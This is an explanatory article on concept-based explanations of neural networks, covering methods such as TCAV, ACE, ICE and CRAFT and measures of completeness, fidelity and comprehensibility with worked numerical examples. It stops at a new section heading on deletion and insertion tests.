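# Do concept-based explanations reproduce a neural network's behaviour, and can people understand the ones that do?

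## What is a concept-based explanation, and what does it mean to test one?

A concept-based explanation describes a neural network's behaviour in terms of properties that people can recognise, such as a striped texture, a wheel or the negative tone of a film review. Earlier explanation methods for image classifiers mostly produced heatmaps, which mark the pixels that mattered for a decision. A heatmap shows where the evidence was but not what it was. If it highlights a zebra's flank, the network could be responding to the stripes, the colour or the outline of the body. Concept-based methods identify patterns inside the network that correspond to recognisable properties, then estimate how much each one contributes to the output. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first such method, and researchers have since extended the approach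 from images to text classifiers and large language models.

A concept-based explanation has to be understandable to people and faithful to the model, two requirements that *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) presents together. Testing an explanation means checking both, and the checks are quite different.

### Activations, directions and scores

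ResNet-50 is a widely used image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. It processes a photograph through a stack of layers, each computing new numbers from the previous layer's output. An analyst can split this stack at any layer without changing the model. The layers before the split form a function h, which turns the image x into a vector h(x), called the activation. The layers after it form a function g, which turns the activation into 1,000 class scores, so the whole model is f(x) = g(h(x)). If the split falls just before the last layer, the activation has 2,048 entries and g is a single linear layer. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) builds on this split, as does nearly every method in the field.

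A single entry of the activation is usually hard to interpret, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Most methods therefore treat a concept as a direction, a fixed vector v with one entry per unit, which can combine many units. The concept score measures how strongly the concept is present in one input. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) uses the simplest form of this score, the inner product of the activation with v. A photograph of a rabbit would score high on a "fur" direction and low on a "wheel" direction.

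The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that directions in a network's activations correspond to human concepts. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) examine a version in which an activation is a sum of a few directions from a very large, nearly perpendicular set, and each direction matches something a person could name. They point out that a decomposition can have the expected geometry, with few active directions and little overlap between them, and still not match human concepts. They also cite work arguing that some concepts span several dimensions or interact with one another, in which case a single direction could not fully represent them.

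### Concepts that people name in advance

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), a method from Kim and colleagues, starts from a concept the user already has in mind. To test whether a classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, the user collects photographs of striped things and random photographs, and runs both sets through h. For some of the experiments, 30 images of the concept from a search engine were enough. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The concept direction v is the vector perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary, pointing to the striped side.

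For each zebra photograph, TCAV computes how fast the zebra score rises as the activation moves a tiny step along v:

S(x) = ∇g_zebra(h(x)) · v

The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive. Any set of photographs, even a random one, produces some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with fresh random batches, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. On two standard image classifiers, some of the results were expected, such as red mattering for fire engines and stripes for zebras.

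TCAV can only test concepts that someone has proposed and illustrated with examples, so it will not find something the network relies on if nobody suspected it.

### Concepts that an algorithm discovers

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a method that chooses concepts automatically. ACE takes about 50 images of one class and cuts each into segments at three resolutions, so the pieces range from patches of texture to whole objects. It enlarges each segment to full image size, runs it through the network and clusters the resulting activations. It then discards outliers, treats each remaining cluster as a concept and ranks the concepts by their TCAV scores. In ImageNet's basketball class, ACE ranked the players' jerseys above the ball. The researchers found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they checked.

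*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (ICE; Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) and *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) later replaced clustering with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). The activations of many images form the rows of a matrix A, which NMF approximates as the product of two smaller matrices without negative entries, A ≈ UVᵀ. The columns of V are the concept directions, and each row of U holds the concept scores of one image. Because no entries are negative, each activation is approximated by a sum of parts, which tend to be things like ears or fur. ICE records where in the image a concept occurs, while CRAFT works on image crops and averages over position. For the class "chain saw", CRAFT returned concepts that Fel, Picard and colleagues interpreted as the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation,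 jeans and a tree trunk.

Principal component analysis (PCA) picks the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. For a given number of directions, no other linear method rebuilds the activations more accurately. But within a class, variation is a poor measure of relevance. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that a dog's head that appears in every dog photograph adds little variation, so PCA may miss it.

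A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild activations using only a few directions at a time from a large dictionary. The dictionary usually has more directions than the activation has entries, because networks are thought to represent more concepts in a layer than the layer has units.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues showed that all four families minimise the distance between A and UVᵀ, under different constraints. Clustering assigns one concept to each activation, PCA requires perpendicular directions, NMF requires non-negative numbers, and a sparse autoencoder limits the number of nonzero scores. On a ResNet-50, the relative reconstruction error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for clustering. The shared objective doesn't include g, the half of the model that produces the output, so a concept set can reconstruct activations quite well and still lose the small component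 that a decision depends on.

### Three parts that can each fail

In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) divide a concept-based explanation into the concept set, the importance scores and how each concept is presented to the reader. A fault in any one of these spoils the explanation.

The concept set fails when it omits something the model uses, such as the dog's head, but importance scores can fail even when the set is good. TCAV counts only the sign of the derivative, so a concept that slightly raises the class score on every image receives the maximum score of 1. According to the CRAFT paper, derivatives in large networks are also noisy, and more so the further the chosen layer is from the output. CRAFT instead multiplies each concept score by a random number between 0 and 1, which weakens or removes the concept. It then calculates the share of the resulting variation in the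 output that is due to each concept, known as a Sobol index.

A direction is a list of numbers, so someone has to present it in a form people can understand. For images, this is usually a handful of patches with the highest concept scores. For text, it may be the words that activate the concept most strongly, or a label written by a person or a language model. Poché and colleagues call the choice of presentation an open question. When Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to describe ACE's concepts in one word, on average 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. For one set of patches, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head", which are different hypotheses about the network.

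Labels supplied in advance can also mislead, because a direction may respond to things a reader wouldn't guess from its label. Kim and colleagues built a direction from pictures labelled "CEO" and used it to sort images of stripes. Pinstripes ranked highest, presumably because CEOs often wear pinstriped suits.

### Faithfulness and comprehensibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Comprehensibility is how well people can recognise the concepts and reason with them. It is related to plausibility, but people can understand an explanation without being convinced by it. Plausibility and comprehensibility both depend on the reader, whereas faithfulness depends only on the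 explanation and the model.

A readable explanation can be unfaithful. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) compared concept sets for an image classifier's "rabbit" class. CRAFT's top concept was the head, which is what most people would look for. Their own method, which also penalises disagreement with the model's predictions, ranked body fur first and did better on their faithfulness scores. That comparison depends on whether the scores are valid, but a second result does not. The researchers took images that the network classified with 100% accuracy, replaced the activations with CRAFT's reconstructions and ran the rest of the network. Accuracy for the class "Train" fell to 40%, so CRAFT's concepts had lost information that the network needed to classify the other 60% correctly.

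In the experiments on ICE, by contrast, the method with the highest fidelity produced the least recognisable concepts. Zhang and colleagues measured fidelity as the share of images on which the model gives the same label after its activations have been rebuilt from the concepts. PCA did best, NMF came close behind and clustering did worst. They then showed 157 people an image with one concept highlighted and asked which of five sets of sample patches matched it. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, participants correctly matched 74.4% of the NMF concepts, 66.3% of the clustering concepts and 37.8% of the PCA concepts.

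The groups were small, about 17 people each, and the researchers excluded anyone who scored below chance, but the gap between NMF and PCA recurred in all three settings. Clustering's good result did not hold on a second network, where it fell to 44.8%, not significantly different from PCA. NMF gave up a little fidelity but roughly doubled the rate at which people recognised its concepts.

Asking people whether they understand an explanation can't replace testing them, because they can be confident and wrong. On ResNet-50, participants who saw PCA concepts reported the same confidence as those who saw NMF concepts, 78%, although the PCA group was wrong most of the time. In the test on bird photographs, however, confidence did drop with PCA.

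Human evaluation cannot replace a test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because they would need to know already how the model reasoned, and then they would not need the explanation. Better performance with an explanation does not show that it is faithful either. They imagine a text classifier whose explanations highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model worked.

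Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model loses something. The degree can vary within a single explanation. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) audits a concept by masking the image regions that belong to it and recording how the concept's response shifts. The results differed from one concept to the next, and *ConceptSMILE* concludes that each concept needs its own audit, however understandable it is.

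Comprehensibility has proved just as hard to measure with a formula. Chiaburu and colleagues tested the standard automatic measures for sparse autoencoders on image models, such as sparsity and the overlap between directions. These measures did not correlate with one another or with a score that the team had checked in a user study.

### Important concepts that do not add up to the prediction

Ghorbani and colleagues list three properties that a concept should have, without claiming that the list is complete. *Meaningfulness* requires an example of the concept to make sense on its own, and different people to attach similar meanings to it. *Coherency* requires examples of one concept to look alike and to differ from examples of other concepts. *Importance* requires the concept's presence to be necessary for predicting the class correctly.

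The first two properties concern comprehensibility, and ACE does well on them. Participants picked the odd one out among six images 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for hand-labelled concepts. Importance is the only one of the three properties that involves the model, and it applies to one concept at a time. None of the three requires that the concepts together suffice to produce the output.

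The researchers tested sufficiency in a separate experiment. They pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image and gave the collage to the network. The network classified more than 80% of the collages correctly for 20 of the 100 classes, and more than 40% for somewhat more than half of the classes. In the remaining classes, the four concepts usually failed to produce the right prediction. Part of that failure may be because the collages destroy the layout of the object.

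With ResNet-50 cut before its last layer, the gap can be written down exactly. The score for "rabbit" is w · a + b, where a is the activation, w the weights for that class and b a constant. Suppose the concept set rebuilds the activation as u₁v₁ + … + uₖvₖ and leaves a remainder r. Then, as Zhang and colleagues set out for ICE,

rabbit score = u₁(w · v₁) + … + uₖ(w · vₖ) + w · r + b

Each term uᵢ(w · vᵢ) is the contribution of one concept. The explanation omits w · r, which can determine whether the network predicts "rabbit" or "hare" even when all the concept contributions are large and correctly calculated.

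Yeh and colleagues give an extreme case, in which a model reads a row of on-off switches and outputs 1 if an odd number are on. Suppose there are eleven switches and an explanation covers ten. Flipping any one of the ten always changes the output, so each is as important as a concept can be. Yet someone who knows the state of all ten can predict the output no better than chance, because the eleventh switch is equally likely to be on or off. Yeh and colleagues therefore score the set as a whole, by how much of the model's accuracy a decoder can recover from the concept scores alone.

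## How is it measured whether concepts reproduce a model's outputs?

Yeh, Kim and colleagues, in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), measure a whole set of concepts with a completeness score. The score is 0 when a decoder working from the concept scores does no better than guessing, and 1 when the decoder is as accurate as the original model. Other measures compare the outputs that the concepts produce with the model's outputs instead of with the correct answers.

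### The completeness score

Let h again be the layers up to the chosen one and g the remaining layers, so that f(x) = g(h(x)). Many image classifiers compute the activation h(x) in pieces, one for each region of the image. VGG-16, an older image classifier, has a layer whose activation consists of 49 vectors of 512 numbers, each depending on one square of the image. Yeh and colleagues take the inner product of every vector with every concept direction. They set values below a threshold to zero, because a low value means only that the concept is absent, and rescale each region's scores to unit length. With five concepts and 49 regions, the concept scores s(x) contain 245 numbers, while the activation contains 25,088.

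A decoder D then turns the concept scores back into an activation, and the network's own later layers g turn that activation into a prediction. In the experiments, D is a small network with 500 hidden units. The researchers train it to make g(D(s(x))) predict the correct label, and they leave g unchanged. The completeness score is

completeness = (accuracy of g(D(s(x))) with the best D − chance) / (accuracy of f(x) − chance)

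where both accuracies come from labelled validation data. Subtracting chance sets the bottom of the scale at 0, and dividing by the model's own margin over chance puts a concept set that matches the model's accuracy at 1.

Suppose a model sorts animal photographs into 50 equally common classes, so guessing is right 2% of the time. The model is right 90% of the time, and a decoder that sees only the concept scores is right 80% of the time. The completeness score is (0.80 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 0.89. The score can exceed 1. If the decoder learned to correct some of the model's mistakes and reached 92%, the score would be about 1.02.

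Yeh and colleagues keep g rather than train a new classifier on the concept scores because this takes account of the model under study and because training only D takes much less computation. But g constrains the result less than it seems to, because the formula allows D to be any function. D could itself compute the class from the concept scores and then output a stored activation that g assigns to that class. The completeness score therefore mainly measures how much information about the class the concept scores contain, whether or not the original network used that information. Yeh and colleagues note in their 2022 survey that even scores along a random direction contain some predictive information, so a high completeness score does not show that the concepts are the right ones.

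A low completeness score is easier to interpret. Someone who has tested hand-picked concepts with TCAV can compute the completeness of the whole list and, if it is low, look for missing concepts. Yeh and colleagues also suggest that if the score is high but the concepts make no sense to people, the model may rely on properties that are hard to explain.

The completeness score can change abruptly. If the eleven switches in the row are added as concepts one at a time, the score stays at 0 until the last one is added. It is (0.5 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0 with any ten switches and (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 1 with all eleven.

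### The score for a single concept

For the simplest case, no decoder is necessary. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, considered a model with two possible outputs, f(x) = +1 or −1, and one concept that is either present, c(x) = +1, or absent, c(x) = −1. They also replaced the true labels with the model's own predictions. The best possible decoder then has the accuracy

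½ + ½ Σ |E[f(x) | c(x) = ℓ]| · P(c(x) = ℓ), summed over ℓ = +1 and ℓ = −1

The decoder's only input is whether the concept is present, so its accuracy is highest when it outputs the model's more common prediction in each of the two groups. If the model predicts "zebra" for a share p of a group, the decoder matches the model on a share of that group equal to the larger of p and 1 − p. This share equals ½ + ½|2p − 1|, where 2p − 1 is the average of f over the group.

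Suppose half of all photographs contain stripes, and the model predicts "zebra" for 90% of the striped photographs and 20% of the others. The averages are 0.8 and −0.6, so the formula gives ½ + ½(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.85. Chance is 0.5, so the completeness of "stripes" is (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.7.

The formula can also give misleading scores when classes are very uneven. If the model predicts "zebra" for only 1% of photographs, a decoder that always answers "not zebra" is right 99% of the time, whatever the concept is. If chance is set at 0.5, even an irrelevant concept would have a completeness of 0.98. For very uneven classes, chance must therefore be set to the accuracy of always answering with the most common class.

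Feng and colleagues interpret completeness as a measure of sufficiency, meaning how far the concept determines the prediction. They show that, under restrictive assumptions about the last layer, a version of TCAV measures necessity, meaning how consistently the concept is present when the model predicts the class. Belonging to the cat family, for example, is necessary for being a Persian cat but not sufficient. A concept can therefore score high on TCAV and low on completeness without either score being wrong.

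### Finding complete concepts and dividing the credit

Yeh and colleagues use completeness to find concepts as well as to evaluate them. Their method adjusts the concept directions and the decoder together to maximise

log-probability of the correct label + λ₁ · (closeness of each concept to its nearest patches) − λ₂ · (similarity between different concepts)

The log-probability is a smooth substitute for accuracy, and the other two terms are meant to help the reader. For each concept, the method finds the K patches of training images whose activations lie closest to the concept direction, where K is half the average number of images in a class. One term rewards the concept for being close to these patches, which is meant to make the patches a reader sees resemble one another. The last term discourages the method from finding the same concept twice.

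These extra terms depend only on activations, so they reward patches that the network represents similarly, which may not look alike to a person. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between comprehensibility and completeness. In an appendix to their 2019 preprint, Yeh and colleagues treat completeness as a minimum requirement, advising large weights that still keep it high, usually above 0.95.

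Once a concept set has a high score, the next step is to divide the credit among its members. ConceptSHAP does this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort. Write η(S) for the completeness of a group of concepts S, and m for the total number of concepts. The importance of concept i is

Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] · [ η(S with i) − η(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out concept i. The second bracket is the completeness that the concept adds to the group. The weights make the sum equal to the concept's average addition over all the orders in which someone could add the concepts one by one.

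Two concepts might have completeness 0.6 and 0.5 on their own and 0.8 together. The stronger concept adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its importance is the average, 0.45. The other adds 0.5 or 0.2, so its importance is 0.35. The two values sum to 0.8, the completeness of the pair. Each of the eleven switches adds 1 if it comes last and nothing otherwise, so each has an importance of 1/11.

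The Shapley value is the only rule for assigning importance to concepts that has the four properties Yeh and colleagues want. The importances add up to the completeness of the full set of concepts. Concepts that make the same difference to every group receive equal importance, and a concept that never makes a difference receives zero. If a completeness score is a weighted sum of two others, each concept's importance is the same weighted sum, which lets the researchers break down importance by class.

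An importance score of this kind depends on which other concepts are in the set. If two concepts carry the same information and either alone has a completeness of 0.8, each receives 0.4, and deleting one would raise the other's score to 0.8. Exact scores also take a lot of computation, because 53 concepts form about nine quadrillion groups. Yeh and colleagues estimate the scores by regression instead.

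### Shapes, animals and film reviews

Yeh and colleagues generated 60,000 images to test the method on a problem where they knew the right answer. Each image contained up to 15 kinds of shape in random colours and positions, and had 15 yes-or-no labels. The labels depended on only five of the shapes, through logical rules such as "exactly one of shapes 2 and 3 is present". A five-layer network learned the labels with an accuracy of 0.999, so it must have used the five shapes.

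The researchers then extracted five concepts with each of five methods and recruited 20 graduate students who knew some machine learning. For each concept, a participant looked at the ten closest patches and picked the shape the patches shared from the list of 15. Each participant judged two methods, so each method had eight participants. The researchers also computed an alignment score, which measures how accurately the best-matching concepts separate images that contain a relevant shape from images that do not.

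| Method | Relevant shapes found (of 5) | Answers matching the majority (of 5) | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.98 |
| PCA | 3.9 | 4.4 | 0.88 |
| Clustering | 3.8 | 4.8 | 0.86 |
| ACE with square patches | 3.0 | 4.6 | 0.74 |
| ACE with image segments | 2.8 | 4.8 | not computed |

Participants could see what the patches for ACE's concepts had in common, and they agreed about these concepts almost as much as about those of the new method. But on average they recovered only three of the five shapes that the network used, so ACE's concepts left out part of what determined the output. The preprint describes how the older methods failed: ACE found the same shape twice, one PCA concept showed two shapes in all ten patches, and one of the clusters corresponded to a shape that did not matter.

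The test favoured the new method, which trains on labels that depend on exactly those five shapes, while PCA and clustering never use the labels. But ACE did worst, even though it uses the network's gradients to rank its concepts.

The second experiment used Animals with Attributes, a set of photographs of 50 kinds of animal, and a classifier with an accuracy of 0.9. The method began with 70 concepts, and the researchers removed near-duplicates, leaving 53. These were more complete than the concepts from the other methods. The concepts apply across classes, so one explanation can show what several animals have in common. A grass texture mattered for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, and an oval head with large round eyes mattered for rabbits, squirrels and weasels. Other concepts represented backgrounds such as sky, sand and asphalt-like grey ground. A model that recognises a rabbit by the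 grass behind it may be accurate on these photographs and fail elsewhere, and a concept set limited to parts of animals would not reveal that it relies on the grass.

In a small test of comprehensibility, ten people saw four images of a concept and chose a fifth that belonged with them from three options. They were right 73% of the time for the new method, 60% for clustering and 27% for PCA, where guessing would give 33%. The test covered three concepts per method, so they gave 22, 18 and 8 correct answers out of 30. The gap to PCA is large, but a difference of four answers is too small to establish an advantage over clustering.

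For text, Yeh and colleagues used a classifier that labels film reviews from the website IMDB as positive or negative, again with an accuracy of 0.9. The method scores runs of ten consecutive words. Four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97:

- Concept 1 is direct criticism, with frequent words such as "worst" and "awful". Its importance is 0.280.
- Concept 2 is indirect negativity, with words such as "not" and "doesn't" and ratings of 1 or 2. Its importance is 0.306.
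- Concept 3 is mostly plot description with a mildly positive tone. Its importance is 0.174.
- Concept 4 is strong praise, such as "excellent" and "perfectly". Its importance is 0.141.

The importances add up to 0.90, although they should add up to 0.97. Estimating them by regression may account for the difference.

The researchers then added five phrases typical of one concept to the end of every test review. The average output, where 1 is fully positive, started at 0.516. It fell to 0.103 with phrases from concept 1 and to 0.364 with concept 2, and rose to 0.594 with concept 3 and 0.678 with concept 4. Adding five random sentences instead barely changed the average, which was then 0.498. So phrases typical of a concept do move the classifier in the expected direction, although phrases with words like "awful" would probably move any classifier of film reviews.

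Concept 2 moved the output less than concept 1 but has the higher importance. Yeh and colleagues suggest that it helps with mildly negative reviews, which concept 1 misses. How strongly a concept affects the output is different from how much it contributes to completeness, so a reader who sees only one could draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

A score of 0.97 is easier to reach with two classes of review than with fifty kinds of animal, because a single number that ranks reviews from negative to positive can determine the whole prediction.

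### Equal accuracy without agreement

The completeness score can be perfect even when the concept-based copy g(D(s(x))) and the model give different outputs, because both of the score's accuracies measure agreement with the true labels. Suppose that, out of a thousand images, the model misclassifies images 1 to 100 and the copy misclassifies images 101 to 200. Both are 90% accurate, so completeness is 1. But exactly one of them is right on each of those 200 images, so they agree on only 80% of the thousand.

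For the film reviews, a completeness of 0.97 means that the copy had an accuracy of about 0.89, given the model's accuracy of 0.9 and chance accuracy of 0.5. With that same score, the model and its copy could agree on anywhere from about 79% of reviews, if their mistakes do not overlap at all, to about 99%, if their mistakes overlap as much as possible.

The true overlap is probably large, since the decoder works from the model's activations. But training the decoder on true labels rewards it for correcting the model's mistakes, which are often what people want explained. If a classifier labels a hare as a rabbit, an explanation of that output should lead to "rabbit", but the decoder is trained to output "hare". The problem hardly arises in the experiment with shapes, because the network was almost never wrong.

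Feng and colleagues give a practical reason for replacing the labels with the model's predictions. Someone studying how a person's profession influences a model that decides on loans doesn't need to know whether that person later repaid the loan. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, also recommends using the model's predictions to evaluate simple models that imitate complex ones. It defines fidelity as the agreement between the model's output and the explanation's output on the same input, and calls this more informative than comparing each with the true labels.

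In *Now You See Me (CME)*, Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020) start with concepts that people have labelled on a small number of images, such as 15 per species for bird photographs. For each concept, they find the layer of the network that predicts it best. They then train a decision tree or a logistic regression to predict the network's own output labels from the predicted concepts. The result is a surrogate, a procedure that turns an explanation into predicted outputs, and its fidelity is how well those predictions match the network's outputs.

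People can read this surrogate's whole route from concepts to output, for instance as the branches of a tree. But it replaces all of g, so high agreement would show only that a simple rule over the concepts gives the same answers as the network. The network's later layers could be computing those answers in another way.

### Comparing outputs directly

Zhang and colleagues keep g and also prevent the decoder from learning the task. Their method, ICE, uses the same surrogate as the completeness score, f̂(x) = g(D(s(x))), but obtains D by factorising the activations, without labels. Because D is fitted only to reconstruct the activations, the measure does not count information in the concepts that would need a new decoder to extract.

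One of ICE's two metrics is top-class agreement, the share of images that keep their label. The other, relative error, concerns the class score itself:

relative error = Σ |f(x) − f̂(x)| / Σ |f(x)|

where both sums run over the test images and f(x) is the score for the correct class before any conversion to probabilities. Dividing by the total size of the original scores makes the result comparable between models that produce large scores and models that produce small ones.

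Top-class agreement and relative error can disagree. Suppose the model gives "rabbit" 10.0 and "hare" 9.8, and the surrogate gives them 9.8 and 9.9. The rabbit score is off by only 2%, but the predicted class has changed. If the surrogate instead halves every score, the predicted class stays the same but the relative error is 50%. Top-class agreement suits someone who wants to know why the model chose a label, whereas relative error matters more if the explanation divides a score into contributions.

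Zhang and colleagues evaluated both metrics for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and for 200 bird species, with 5 to 50 concepts per class. The methods ranked in the same order on both metrics, with PCA first and clustering last. Every method improved as concepts were added, but NMF fell further behind PCA. The agreement figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers limited the surrogate to five candidate classes.

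They also point out that someone who needs exact explanations could discard the end of the original model and use the surrogate as the classifier, which the explanation would then describe exactly. With 30 or more concepts from NMF or PCA, this lowers accuracy by 2 to 5%.

Researchers who study language models more often compare the model's prediction loss before and after they substitute the rebuilt activations.

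### From reconstruction error to fidelity error

Rebuilding an activation accurately ought to preserve the output, and Kůr and colleagues proved when it does. They define three errors, each of which is a root-mean-square difference over the same set of inputs:

- Reconstruction error (RE) is the difference between the activation h(x) and the rebuilt activation D(s(x)).
- Fidelity error (FE) is the difference between the model's output f(x) and the output g(D(s(x))) that it produces from the rebuilt activation.
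- Completeness error (CE) is the difference between f(x) and the best prediction of f(x) that any function could make from the concept scores s(x).

Completeness error keeps the central idea of the completeness score, that concept scores should contain enough information to recover the output, but its target is the model's output and not the true label. It also allows any function of the concept scores, whereas the completeness score requires the decoder to work through g. The theorem is

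CE ≤ FE ≤ L · RE

where L is a number that limits how much g can magnify a difference between two activations.

The proof is short. The left inequality holds because the function that first applies D and then g is one of the functions that could predict f(x) from the concept scores. The best function cannot be worse than this one. For the right inequality, the definition of L means that for every input

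‖f(x) − g(D(s(x)))‖ = ‖g(h(x)) − g(D(s(x)))‖ ≤ L · ‖h(x) − D(s(x))‖

Squaring both sides, averaging over the inputs and taking the square root gives FE ≤ L · RE.

The left inequality holds for any g, while the right one requires g to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a finite L exists. Many common networks meet this condition, but the only easy way to find L for a deep network is to multiply together the maximum factors by which each layer can enlarge a difference. Ten layers that can each double a difference give L = 1,024, even if no actual error grows that much. L stops mattering only when the reconstruction is perfect, because g then receives the original activation.

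Yeh and colleagues had warned about this magnification in their preprint. They proved that PCA, which minimises reconstruction error, also maximises a version of completeness, but only under conditions they call extremely stringent, including that g preserves distances and the model makes no mistakes. In an ordinary deep network, two activations that are close together can lead to very different outputs.

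The theorem guarantees a small fidelity error when the reconstruction error is small and L is moderate, but a large reconstruction error does not imply a large fidelity error. Suppose the model has a single output w · a + b, where a is the activation, and the concept set consists of the single direction w. The concept score w · a reproduces the output exactly, so the fidelity error is zero, even though the rebuilt activation has lost almost all other information. Perfect fidelity is easy to achieve this way, but the explanation is useless to a reader because w combines everything the model responds to.

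The predicted class can change even when the fidelity error is small. This can happen only if some class score moves by at least half the gap between the two highest scores. An average error that changes no predictions for images where this gap is wide may change many where it is narrow, so top-class agreement is also worth reporting.

### How loose the bounds are on a real network

Kůr and colleagues tested the theorem on a ResNet-50. They split the network in two places, directly before the last layer and after the last convolutional block, where the activation still has 49 regions. The rest of the network after either split is linear apart from a constant, so they could calculate L exactly. They fitted PCA, NMF, clustering, a sparse autoencoder and an autoencoder with a nonlinear decoder, each with 5, 25 and 50 concepts, and repeated everything with three random samples of 25,000 images.

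The inequalities held every time, as they must. Before the last layer, fidelity error was 25 to 27% of the bound L · RE, so the bound was about four times the actual error. At the earlier split, fidelity error was 9 to 11% of the bound, so the bound was about ten times the actual error.

The bound is loose for two reasons. First, L is set by the direction in which g magnifies errors most, and the reconstruction errors mostly lay in other directions. This alone reduces the error to about 26% of the bound. Second, at the earlier split, g averages over the 49 regions, so errors in different regions partly cancel. Averaging leaves about 38% of the remaining error, which brings the total to about 10% of the bound (0.26 × 0.38 ≈ 0.10).

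The ratio hardly varied between methods or with the number of concepts. Reconstruction error is therefore a good guide to fidelity error in this setting, and a method with half the reconstruction error also has about half the fidelity error. This is more reassuring than the theory, under which a tiny reconstruction error can fall exactly where the output is most sensitive. But the result is an average over 1,000 class scores and thousands of images, so it could hide a class whose decisive feature is missing. It also doesn't show whether the same relationship holds for splits deeper in the network, where g is not linear and L is hard to compute.

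The fidelity errors were large. For the predicted class, the score from the rebuilt activation was off by about 6. If the other scores stay the same, that multiplies or divides the model's odds for that class by about 400. So a mathematical guarantee can hold perfectly for an explanation that reproduces the model badly. Errors this large are not surprising, since the researchers used at most 50 concepts for 1,000 classes, whereas ICE fits a separate set for each class.

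Nobody can compute completeness error exactly, because it depends on the best possible function for predicting the outputs from the concept scores. Kůr and colleagues instead trained new functions to make this prediction, some with a small neural network as a correction. These reduced the error by at most about 9% compared with g(D(s(x))). The original decoders were therefore already close to the best functions found, and most of the error appears to come from information missing from the concept scores. A better function might still exist, except for clustering before the last layer. There the concept scores contain little information beyond which cluster an image belongs to, and the decoder already gives the average output for that cluster.

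### Contributions that add up to the output

Explanations often present a prediction as a sum of contributions from concepts such as "ears" and "fur". Attribution completeness is the requirement that these contributions, together with a baseline, add up to the model's output. ConceptSHAP does not meet this requirement, because it divides a score for the whole dataset among the concepts rather than the output for one image.

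Kůr and colleagues examine three ways to calculate a concept's contribution. Insertion starts with every concept score at zero and adds one concept. Occlusion starts with all the concepts and removes one. The third multiplies the concept score by the derivative of the output with respect to that score. If both the decoder and g are linear apart from a constant, all three give the same number, and the contributions add up exactly to the surrogate's output. This is the case for PCA, NMF, clustering and ordinary sparse autoencoders when the split comes just before the last layer. Each contribution is then the term uᵢ(w · vᵢ) from the formula for the rabbit score.

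The sum is still the surrogate's output and not the model's. Kůr and colleagues therefore separate the total error into two parts:

attribution error ≤ fidelity error + additivity error

Additivity error is the difference between the sum of the contributions and the surrogate's output. It is zero in the linear case, so all of the attribution error is fidelity error. Contributions that add up exactly to the surrogate's output can therefore still differ from the original model's output by the full fidelity error.

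When the decoder or g is nonlinear, concepts can interact, and adding up their separate effects may count an interaction twice or miss it. The resulting additivity error is provably at most M times a measure of how large the concept scores are, where M limits how quickly the surrogate's slope can change. This bound was of little practical use, since for the autoencoder with a nonlinear decoder, the total bound was roughly 250 to 700 times the actual attribution error.

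The actual additivity errors depended on the method of calculation. They stayed at or below 0.25 for derivatives, but with 50 concepts they reached 3.5 for insertion and 4.5 for occlusion. Going from 5 to 50 concepts reduced the fidelity error, but the attribution error for insertion hardly changed because the additivity error grew. For occlusion, the attribution error fell below the fidelity error because the fidelity and additivity errors partly cancelled.

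## Does removing a concept show that the model relied on it?

If a model's output drops sharply when a researcher removes a concept, the model probably relied on that concept, provided the removal did no other damage. An unchanged output is weaker evidence that the model did not rely on the concept, because another concept may have been enough to produce the same output.

Reproduction scores cannot show whether the model relied on a concept, because concept scores can contain information that the model never uses. Fel, Boutin and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a St Bernard. A "grass" concept may help to describe the network's activation even if the network recognises the dog without it. Suppose that in some dataset every St Bernard stands on grass and no other dog does. "Grass" would then have a completeness of 1 even if the later layers did not use it. Ordinary photographs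 from this dataset cannot show whether the network uses grass, because grass and St Bernards always occur together. To find out, someone has to change only the grass score and check whether the output changes.

### Deletion and insertion step by step

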